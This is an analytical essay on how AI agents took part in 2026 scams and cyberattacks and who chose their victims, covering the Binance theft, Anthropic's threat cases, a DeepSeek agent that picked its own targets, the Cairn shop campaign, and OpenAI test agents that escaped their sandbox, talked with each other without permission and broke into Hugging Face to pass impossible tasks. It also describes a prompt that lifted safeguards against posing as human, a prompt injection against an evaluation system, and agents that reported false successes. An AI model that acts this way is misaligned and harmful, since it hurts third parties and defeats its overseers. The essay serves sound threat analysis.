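None of the insiders reported a compound that had automated the whole courtship. They said cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. That barrier may not last, and it evidently did not stop the dating-app studio about a year later. The insiders had a separate reason for keeping people in the final stage. They considered it too critical to delegate, because it required improvisation and a careful reading of the victim's emotions, and a mistake could waste weeks of work.

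In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Gressel and colleagues also use this figure for scam labour in general, although one division is weak evidence for that. Still, it suggests that an organisation could automate most of its labour while a small group kept control of the money.

The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could build trust. They told volunteers to expect seven days of WhatsApp chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was the agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The agent split up long messages, added small typing errors and waited before replying. One sentence in its instructions overrode the models' safeguards against posing as human.

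On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with about ten of the 22 people who completed the study (46 per cent), and the human partners with about four (18 per cent). Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the agent (p = 0.004), though their ratings of the two partners' reliability did not differ significantly (p = 0.076).

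These results are concerning, but the comparison is rough. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and no professional scamming experience. They also recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, which could explain some of the difference. And installing a free app doesn't show that a volunteer would hand over any savings.

The experiment also does not show whether a model could judge when to ask for money, because the researchers chose the volunteers and the request, and scheduled the request for the seventh day. The agent did make smaller decisions about timing. After a long silence, a model judged whether the volunteer seemed open to more conversation, and the agent sent a friendly message only if so.

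### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance described the theft as a months-long campaign, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs its wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a version that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident told The Straits Times that the malicious version had appeared in a search advertisement (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). Binance noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his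 job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached a second engineer through a job site, where his profile mentioned his time at Binance. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* describes two rounds of fake interviews. The first was a live video call with a supposed recruiter, who shared a social media account full of personal photos to gain his trust. In the second, someone posing as a chief executive had him download a coding assignment onto his work computer, and malware in the assignment gave the attackers access.

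On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to deploy software to Binance's systems. The attackers waited nine days and then used it, with stolen credentials, to start the theft. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes and were still taking other currencies almost four hours after the first theft.

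Ori Segal, chief executive of Cybore, thought the use of the victim's own AI tool was the new part. He told The Jerusalem Post that security experts more often worry about the AI that attackers bring with them, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The other steps involved a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and did not need a language model.

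Segal's reading fits the published timeline, although that timeline comes from Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated. The timeline also doesn't rule out that the attackers used their own AI to prepare the interviews or the malware. The Block and The Straits Times report that the internal tool helped the attackers reach the other computers, but not whether it acted as an agent or only had useful access. In either case, the attackers had been pursuing Binance's engineers for months before they used the tool. Someone who saw only the tool's activity on 20 October might have thought that Binance's AI was attacking the company on its own, when outsiders were using it through an employee's computer that they had taken over.

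## Anthropic's 2026 cases: what people kept for themselves

While the Binance attackers spent months getting into one company, other attackers in 2026 went after dozens of organisations at once by leaving most of the work to AI agents. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes agents that scanned networks, broke in and stole data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days at a time, with little supervision. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what the agents found and reviewing the results.

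Choosing targets meant something different in each of the report's five main cyber cases. Anthropic labels each case with a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number.

| Case | Operator and objective | What people chose | How individual victims came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies seeking intelligence on Ukraine and drones | The organisations and kinds of people to spy on | From the operators' decisions, AI-built lists and hotel guest records |
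| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group engaged in espionage | The industries to scan and where to intervene by hand | From scans that widened the target set for the next scan |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of a criminal collective, after money | Where to look for leaked passwords and keys | By having leaked one that worked |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals, after money and later an unreleased AI model | AI companies as a class | By being one of about thirty such companies |
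| GTG-50029 | A lone French-speaking activist, out to expose a political movement | The movement | By belonging to it, reporting on it or supplying it |

### Targets that followed from a purpose

Anthropic argues that intent distinguishes state services from criminals but skill no longer does, because both can now get skill from a model. GTG-20006's choice of victims shows its intent fairly clearly. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the attribution fits public reports that link the group to Midnight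 Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's SVR foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic cites this case as one with "a human making each individual targeting decision", which is hard to take literally. The spies used AI to gather public information and build lists of people to phish. Automated workflows then registered web domains, sent the emails and monitored whether anyone fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions. Someone may have approved every name on the lists, but the report doesn't mention this.

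The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, regardless of who was staying there. It combined the hotels' guest records with data from the guests' devices to focus on people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. People chose the organisations and the kind of person to target, and AI and the guest records supplied many of the names.

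Scheduled jobs carried out some of the theft with nobody involved. They renewed stolen access tokens, which keep an intruder logged in, and copied files from victims' cloud storage. This is consistent with people choosing the targets, since the jobs worked on accounts the group had already taken over. Scheduling does change the decision about when to stop, because the copying continues until somebody remembers to switch it off, without anyone having to decide each day to carry on.

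The activist in GTG-50029 had a purpose at least as specific. In the spring of 2026, this one person attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had breached at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit gave the activist an administrator's account without a password and worked on at least four sites. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, and the records included people's political opinions.

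The activist then built a search engine from these records and tens of millions of rows of older stolen data, including national health identifiers. Anyone who visited it on the dark web could search by name for people affiliated with the movement. The activist selected these people by affiliation and didn't need to pick them individually. As with the hotels, many people became victims because the activist was looking for a few targets. At one media outlet, a hidden script profiled thousands of readers' browsers while the activist looked for the editorial staff's accounts.

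Anthropic places the activist's campaign at the most autonomous end of its range and the Russian operation's targeting in the middle. Yet the activist's political purpose narrowed the choice of victims about as much as the spies' instructions did. The report doesn't explain how the list of 42 targets was compiled, so the activist may have typed in every name or had agents search for organisations connected with the movement.

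### Victims who turned up

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Its suspected affiliates in GTG-50014 often had a working password or key before they had a victim. One French-speaking operator decided where to look for keys, but who became a victim depended on other people's carelessness. The operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search for access keys that developers had left in the code. Software checked which keys worked and posted those to a Telegram group as they came in. A second search collected stolen keys to GitHub, where programmers store their code. Anthropic traces most of this operator's confirmed breaches to these two sources.

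Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. Nobody had to select those companies, because the affiliate reached them through their supplier.

These breaches don't fit well with Anthropic's general statement that humans stayed in the loop by "setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". The operators defined a search and the type of data to steal. According to the report, they often told the AI to use a credential or fetch data from a broad set of targets, and left it to work out the rest. Many did not understand the networks they were stealing from, which must have limited how well they could review the results.

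The affiliates were more involved in making money. They posted data stolen from a technology provider on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. The French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen payment cards. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Software may still have made some of the financial judgments. The report lists grading credentials for resale value as a routine step but does not specify who or what assigned the grades.

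GTG-50020 also began by stealing data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The criminals took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. They then turned to the AI industry. They fed text containing hidden instructions to one AI company's automated system for evaluating models, which made the system hand over its passwords and keys. These included keys for using several developers' models at the company's expense.

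After finding a method that worked, the attackers repeated it with small changes against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all of them failed. The companies were a means of getting that access, which explains why the attacks were aimed at AI companies rather than businesses in other industries.

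Anthropic lists this operation among the most autonomous, but calls one of its main workflows "human-directed". In that workflow, the operator kept a file for each target defining what the agents should attack. The agents searched for weaknesses in parallel, and the workflow tested whether the access they found worked, then moved on to the next target. In a second workflow, agents attacked a target's web applications without supervision. A person could choose the target for either workflow and then leave it to run, so an attack could be "human-directed" in its choice of victim and still run autonomously. Thirty companies in four days is seven or eight a day, few enough for one person to write a file for each, though the report doesn't establish that the criminals used such files in this campaign.

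When the criminals obtained a victim's AI keys, they automatically switched their own attacks to those keys. They wanted the keys because using them charged the victim for the attacks and made the attacks look like the victim's own activity, and because the keys could be sold. Someone who saw only the agents' activity might have suspected instead that the system was gathering computing resources for itself.

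### A target list that grew by itself

GTG-10007 gave its agents the most influence over where to look next. Anthropic traces the operation to Chinese speakers who were probably in Changsha, Hunan. Two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one operator was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies.

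The group started its scans by giving the system a set of industries. Agents looked up the internet-facing systems of organisations in those industries, identified the software they ran and compared it with known weaknesses. They saved their findings in a memory that lasted between sessions, and each round's findings added targets for the next. After a few rounds, an organisation could be on the list because of something an agent had found at another organisation, and the people in Changsha might never have heard of it. People had still set a rule for selecting targets, because they supplied the industries and designed the loop. But the rule put no fixed limit on which organisations could be added, and the report doesn't show whether anyone checked the additions.

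Another kind of workflow influenced the choice of victims less directly. Agents took apart the software inside network and security equipment, guessed where it might be vulnerable, and wrote and tested attack code until something worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. The group then tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at several governments. Choosing which manufacturer's product to study partly determines the victims, since only that manufacturer's customers will be exposed.

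People spent most of their own effort developing tools, reading the output and exploiting access once they had it. Anthropic reports that the AI workflows targeted organisations globally, but the espionage group concentrated its hands-on work "exclusively on domestic China victims". That pattern is odd for an espionage group, and Anthropic gives no reason for it. The members may have wanted practice or money, or may have found the Chinese networks easier.

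The word "exclusively" is also hard to reconcile with another part of the account, in which the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If people did any of that work by hand, the statement is wrong. Otherwise, an automated workflow took personal records from a foreign government without a person operating it, which would be one of the most significant events in the report and deserves more than a sentence. The published details don't show which happened.

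### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic treats autonomy and severity as separate. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, while the harm of a compromise depends on many other things. The report's best example is probably another part of GTG-10007, in which thirteen agents ran on a schedule with no human in the loop and downloaded material such as US military contract postings. They were about as autonomous as anything in the report, but the material was public, so collecting it did much less direct harm than a break-in.

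The Russian group's intrusion at a North African government technology authority was much more harmful. The spies stole a login for the authority's remote access system and used it to take over the central account server. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. The theft was serious because of the data the authority held, and it would have been just as serious if a person had typed every command.

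Anthropic goes further and writes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations "where a human directed every step". It does not identify these operations, and none of the five cases fits. The Russian operation comes closest, but it had the scheduled thefts and agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole over a terabyte from a technology provider, a theft that the report calls one of the more serious, but the report also names their operation among the most autonomous. The statement may refer to individual break-ins within larger operations, and it may well be true, but readers can't check it against the cases.

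The separation also works better for a single victim than for a whole campaign. An agent that robs 200 companies does roughly 200 times the harm of one that robs a single similar company, even if no theft is worse than another. Anthropic makes the related argument that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential takings about the same, so victims who were hardly worth the trouble become profitable. Much the same happens in Herley's model when conversations become cheap. Autonomy can therefore change who gets attacked even if a human writes every selection rule.

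### A broader sample of 832 accounts

Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual. Guru and colleagues covered more ordinary misuse, most of it less autonomous, in their June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts. Of the account holders, 560 (67 per cent) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers were much less likely to use models for real-time decisions inside a victim's network than for preparation. Many of these account holders were using Claude to build a tool, so the question of whether AI chose the victim hardly arises for them.

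The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, by adding scores for the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to avoid this. In one of their examples, a novice playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Defenders would want to know about the exploit even though the novice has no malicious intent. If the three components had made-up scores of 0, 9 and 9, multiplying them would give a risk of 0, while adding them would give 18.

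The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, not whether an attack will succeed or who chose the victim. GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage group, scored 100 even though its operators had entered every target themselves.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year studied to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people asking for help operating inside networks. People who used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. Part of that difference comes from the scoring method, which gives lateral movement and certain other techniques the most weight.

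The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk or skill. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), Anthropic's summary in IT-Online, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the most capable attackers may be missing from the data because they deliberately avoid Anthropic's models.

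The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue treats stealing a password as the same technique whether a person ordered it or an AI agent chose to do it. It had no entry for an AI selecting targets autonomously or changing course during an attack. Guru and colleagues proposed new categories that would cut across the existing ones and record how attackers link techniques and who or what makes the decisions.

They used version 18 of the catalogue, so their finding may already be partly out of date. Version 20, released in October 2026, added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry MITRE created in March, covers attackers who ask a chatbot which people or organisations to target. One of its examples is Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts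 for phishing. In that entry, the AI gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. Much of the exchange is hidden from the eventual victim, so the victim's security team would have trouble finding out that an AI had suggested the target.

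## Attacks in which agents picked victims from a short instruction

In two campaigns from 2026, operators gave AI agents a short task and left them to attack systems that the operators may never have looked at. Researchers could read both the operators' instructions and the agents' records of their actions because the operators had left their own machines open to the internet.

### One task for DeepSeek

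Unit 42 described one of these machines, the file server that an agent opened by mistake, in a report on 30 July 2026. The operator, who uses the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, is based in Zhuhai, China, and claims to be a security researcher. The operator ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that gives a model a command line, reusable procedures and a link to Telegram, which the operator used to send orders.

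The most detailed evidence comes from a single session on 7 May 2026. Unit 42 recovered no input from the operator after the initial task. The agent started with a publicly known weakness in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, and scanned them. One was running a vulnerable version but lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then abandoned Langflow, noting that there were few installations, "exploitable probably 0", and decided to look for a weakness that affected more systems.

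To choose which software to attack, the agent compared how widely people used ten families of software. It also searched GitHub for attack code published for weaknesses from 2026, sorted by the number of stars users had given each project. It weighed the candidates by severity, number of installations and how feasible an attack looked, and settled on n8n, a tool for automating routine work. The attack code for n8n had 258 stars, and the weakness had the maximum severity score of 10. The agent thought it looked "extremely promising".

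| Stage | Candidates | What the agent found or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Langflow | 84 installations | One vulnerable version, which it failed to break into |
| Comparison of software | 10 product families | n8n |
| Search for n8n | 647,017 installations worldwide | The 25,209 in China |
| Sampling | 25,209 installations | About 100, of which it probed roughly 40 |
| Version check | Roughly 40 installations | Three vulnerable versions, all of which it failed to break into |
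| Wider scan | More than 50 other Chinese installations | None that met the attack's requirements |

The agent's reasons were practical and sometimes poor. It took the stars as a sign that attackers were already exploiting the weakness widely, although people also star code out of interest or to defend against it. It also chose n8n before properly checking what the attack required. It reread the code only after finding vulnerable installations, and then noticed that the attack needed a form open to people without an account, while all the forms it had found required a login.

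The agent's decision to sample mattered as much as its choice of software. It looked at about 0.4 per cent of the Chinese installations, which Unit 42 thinks was probably to save computing power. None of the 50 or so in the last scan had an open form. Finding none in a sample of 50 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 6 per cent, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size. If the sample was typical, as many as 1,500 of the Chinese installations could have had such a form, though only those running old versions would have been vulnerable. The agent might therefore have found a victim if it had scanned more installations.

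Restricting the search to China removed 96 per cent of the possible victims, but Unit 42 doesn't explain whether the operator or the agent did this. If the operator's task mentioned China, the operator gave the agent a fairly strong rule for selecting victims; otherwise, the agent made one of the most important decisions about who would be attacked.

The operator had prepared the agent to search this way. They had written a procedure for DeepSeek to query FOFA and connected a tool that turns ordinary language into FOFA searches. They also maintained a service called 1DayNews, which collects reports of new weaknesses from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over Telegram. The operator evidently tended to start with a weakness and then look for someone who had it. The agent worked in the same order, so its general method probably came from the operator's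 tools, even if nobody told it to move from Langflow to n8n.

Unit 42 estimates that the agent took minutes to do targeting analysis that would take a person hundreds of hours. That estimate seems high. The operator already had scripts for searching FOFA, and checking the versions of 40 systems is not a large job, although researching ten product families from scratch could take a person a long time.

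### What the same operator did by hand

The agent did not fully compromise any of its targets. The operator had more success with manual campaigns, extracting data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems that used another product. Together, the operator and the agent tried to attack more than 460 targets. There may have been many more, because the operator had deleted a file listing the hosts in another batch of attacks.

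The manual campaigns used different weaknesses from the agent's, so the results don't show that the human was better at hacking. The operator may also have had help from AI in the "manual" work. They had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where they developed attack code, and Unit 42 noticed that those folders matched the successful campaigns. No chat logs survived to show what Codex did there. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

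The manual campaigns were mostly opportunistic too. The operator used FOFA to find systems with a known weakness, much as the agent did, and the confirmed victims were spread over three countries and several sectors. The exception was a Malaysian government body, which the operator attacked over several days. The operator adjusted that attack to extract as much data as possible and later returned through a proxy to hide the traffic's origin.

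Unit 42 contrasts this persistence with the agent's indiscriminate attacks on Chinese systems, and takes it as a sign of stronger intent. That is plausible, but the operator may have kept returning partly because they could already exploit the system, whereas the agent never found one it could exploit. Still, the agent's notes give no sign that it considered who owned the systems. They focus on version numbers, settings and the number of installations. An operator who wanted a particular ministry's files would have had to tell the agent to target that ministry.

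### More than 1,200 online shops

The second campaign reached far more victims. In September 2026, Gambit Security reported that agents had helped criminals breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. One of the attackers' tools was Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. The report prompted Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, to search the internet for other Cairn control panels. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) reports more than 20 that were open to anyone and probably belonged to criminals.

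Each Cairn project has a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover to a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or the project stops. A person can add hints to the board while they work. Cairn's author says it was not designed for hacking, and Fagerland agrees that it is a general problem-solving system. He also found panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, who had left their clients' weaknesses visible.

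The busiest group wrote in Chinese and ran 14 of the panels. It accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that Fagerland tracked, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*. It apparently aimed to gain lasting access to online shops and payment systems and make money from them later.

Reuters examined the group's activity independently and published its findings on 19 October, the same day as Fagerland's report. According to the Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the campaign began on 25 September. In about three weeks the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and breached over 100. The instructions were shorter than 100 Chinese characters and mostly described the operator's preferred methods of attack. Successful intrusions took around 23 hours.

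The figure of 100 breaches is less certain than the number of attempts because it depends largely on the agents' own records. Fagerland checked some examples. Clubic's *Pour 5000 dollars, un hacker s'introduit dans plus de 100 sites d'entreprises* describes one, in which the address the agent had reported on an equipment seller's site did lead to a hidden file-upload tool. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said it had contained the threat, the engine maker Cummins was investigating, and two smaller businesses acknowledged breaches. Other victims did not reply. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed, so some of the other entries in these records may also be wrong.

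The cost is also an estimate. Fagerland put the average at about $5 per project, including failures, and the success rate at about 10 per cent. Dividing $5 by 0.10 gives the widely reported $50 per breach, and multiplying $5 by 1,139 projects gives about $5,700, close to the reported total of roughly $5,000. Because both results can be calculated from the same $5 average, the figures don't confirm one another. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) notes that Fagerland had no data on how much text the agents had processed, which is what model providers charge for. The groups also had different definitions of a completed attack. The estimate covers only the use of AI models, not servers or the operator's setup time.

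A DeepSeek model may have done the work in the campaign, which reportedly used both DeepSeek and Claude Code. According to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the name of the component that carried out the tasks combined "claudecode" with "deepseek-v4.1-flash". Fagerland guesses that the operator ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, with DeepSeek's cheaper model inside it. If so, the instructions would have gone to DeepSeek, and Anthropic's logs might have contained very little of the campaign.

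### Who compiled the list of shops

It is unknown whether a person or an AI drew up the list. According to the article on iXBT, the agents selected the shops, but a task quoted by Fagerland suggests that the agents doing the break-ins did not. In this task, which he calls quite typical, the targets were described as "confirmed real shopping/e-commerce websites" in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. They had traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million (presumably visits a month), and a check with Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, had already shown that customers could place orders. The instructions for the agents came after this description.

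Someone or something had therefore found and checked the shops before these agents started. Fagerland believes the group used extensive automation to feed tasks into Cairn. An ordinary script could have filtered a commercial list of websites, other agents could have searched for shops, or a person could have put the list together and used software only to test the checkouts. The criteria suit a thief, because a shop that accepts orders probably handles payments, and the traffic range excludes tiny shops as well as giants that are likely to have better security. Someone had presumably thought about which shops were worth robbing, though an AI could have proposed the limits.

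The agents did choose which systems to attack once they had a target. In one case, after finding no weakness in a large company's main public application, they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. This resembles Claude's "self-directed targeting" in the espionage campaign, except that the Cairn operator may never have considered that company individually.

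Some of the named victims don't obviously fit the rule. SharkNinja said the site in question was separate from its other systems and held only product support information, which is an odd match for a list of working shops. The site Cummins was investigating belonged to an outside supplier. The checks may have let unsuitable sites through, the group may have used other lists, or the agents may have reached these sites while looking for a way into something else. In the last case, the agents would have picked an organisation on nobody's list to help them complete an assigned task.

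The open panels also make it harder to be sure who gave an instruction. They displayed controls for starting and stopping projects, adding information and redirecting agents to different targets. Fagerland did not test whether strangers could use these controls. If they could, a stranger might have chosen some victims without the operator noticing.

### What a rule changes about an attack

Anthropic pointed out that cheaper attacks make more victims worth robbing, and Fagerland's estimates suggest how large the effect could be. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by what a successful break-in brings in exceeds the cost of the attempt. Fagerland estimates that an attempt costs $5 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, so a successful break-in has to bring in more than $50. If a person earning $20 an hour instead spent 23 hours on every attempt and succeeded equally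 often, each attempt would cost $460 and a success would have to bring in more than $4,600.

An operator paying $460 an attempt would want to know a lot about a shop before attacking it, but at $5 an attempt, researching the shop may cost more than attacking it. The operator can then use a rule for choosing victims instead of researching each one, and doesn't need to know their names. Unlike someone who types in the name of a hospital, an operator who asks for any system running a certain program may attack a hospital without deciding to or ever finding out.

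That makes it harder for a victim to work out why it was attacked. A ministry that finds Russian spies in its network can make a good guess at what they wanted. The owner of one shop on the Cairn list might look for a grudge or a competitor, when the shop was picked because it had a working checkout and enough visitors. Investigators can learn more by looking at many victims together, since the pattern of countries and type of business is clear across 1,200 attempts and hardly visible in a single one.

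A rule can also make an attack last longer. When a list of ten companies runs out, the operator has to decide whether to write another. A rule that covers 25,209 installations can keep an agent busy until it finds what it is looking for, the operator stops paying or the agent gives up. DeepSeek gave up on Langflow and started looking for another group of potential victims, apparently without asking the operator.

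An operator who gives an agent a rule for picking victims still sets the objective. DeepSeek preferred n8n because it seemed to offer more systems that were open to attack, which is a sensible criterion if the task is to find systems to break into. That criterion would have been useless to the French-speaking activist, who cared which political movement a victim belonged to. The Cairn agents' task likewise explained their interest in shops, and access to a payment system would have benefited the operator. Neither the DeepSeek case nor the Cairn case includes a victim that makes sense only if the agent wanted something for itself.

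The operator also remains responsible for the victims. A person who orders the robbery of any shop with a working checkout has decided to rob shops, even if they never learn which ones were robbed. But the more an agent has to interpret the instruction, the less we can infer about the person's intent from any particular victim. The operator of the DeepSeek agent clearly wanted to break into other people's systems but may have had no particular interest in n8n.

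### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Several accounts describe these attacks as if nobody was involved. Fagerland, who had assumed that hacking agents would need at least some supervision, told Reuters that his discovery showed commercially available agents carrying out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Unit 42 uses similar language about DeepSeek. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* goes further, saying that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42's evidence doesn't quite support that. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session, but the operator could have been watching the agent work and seen no reason to interrupt.

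Experts from the security companies Kaspersky and Positive Technologies have objected that the term "fully autonomous" leaves out the person who chose the goal and prepared the tools. Both cases support this objection. The DeepSeek operator picked a model with few safety controls, wrote procedures for it and connected it to a search engine for finding victims. The Cairn group ran 14 control panels and a system that supplied them with tasks. An account that starts with the agent's first command leaves out this work, as the percentages for the 2025 espionage campaign probably left out the work of building its framework.

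eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* takes a similar view of another case that Gambit Security uncovered. In August 2026, Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. eSecurity Planet saw this as experienced criminals using agents to get rid of slow manual steps, rather than agents replacing the criminals.

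The objection is right about the word "fully", but preparation by a person should not rule out autonomy altogether. People built or set up every one of these systems, so by that standard no AI attack could count as autonomous, and the word would hide a real difference between the agents. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude had to wait for a person's approval before breaking into a network. DeepSeek moved from one product to another and tried to break into systems it had found itself, with no sign that anyone approved the change. Saying which decisions an agent made without a person is more informative than calling it autonomous. In the DeepSeek session, the agent decided, among other things, which software to attack, which installations to test and when to give up. In the Cairn campaign, the agents chose how to get into each site, but how the sites were chosen remains unexplained.

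In July 2026, agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in an operation reported by the security company Dream. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The published facts don't show whether a person had named all 21 systems or only the first one, with the agents finding the rest by following the connections between them.

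## The OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face

The operators behind the DeepSeek and Cairn attacks wanted to break into other people's systems, even if they left much of the choosing to their agents. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack practice programs. No human had wanted them to attack any company. The agents attacked Hugging Face to try to improve their chances of passing the test.

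Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. These outside researchers could read the agents' written reasoning as well as see their actions. That reasoning is the main evidence for what the agents "wanted" or "believed", but it may leave out some of what drove them.

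### Impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. According to their instructions, agents would fail if they got the flag any other way.

Many of the tasks unintentionally have no solution, because the specified weakness doesn't give an attacker enough control to reach the flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this affects roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of its models.

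From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

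OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents got out of the test environment and communicated with one another without permission. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR.

Agents that could pass a task honestly had little reason to look for help on the board, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

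### How the agents settled on Hugging Face

In May, during unrelated training, an agent that lacked a file had already searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that somebody had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face that month was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for a missing dataset, and the simpler explanation is that agents stuck on different tasks each looked there for that reason, rather than out of a lasting interest in the company.

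On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained records of another developer's model attempting CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent thought the records might be useful and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent known as 38148c found and shared credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet.

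For the rest of that day, some of the agents first requested access to private datasets rather than breaking in, and a few got it. Others received no answer, or Hugging Face rejected them as bots. Early on 11 July, agent 38148c found a way to make the company's servers reveal private data. Another agent repeated the method and posted it for everyone, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing.

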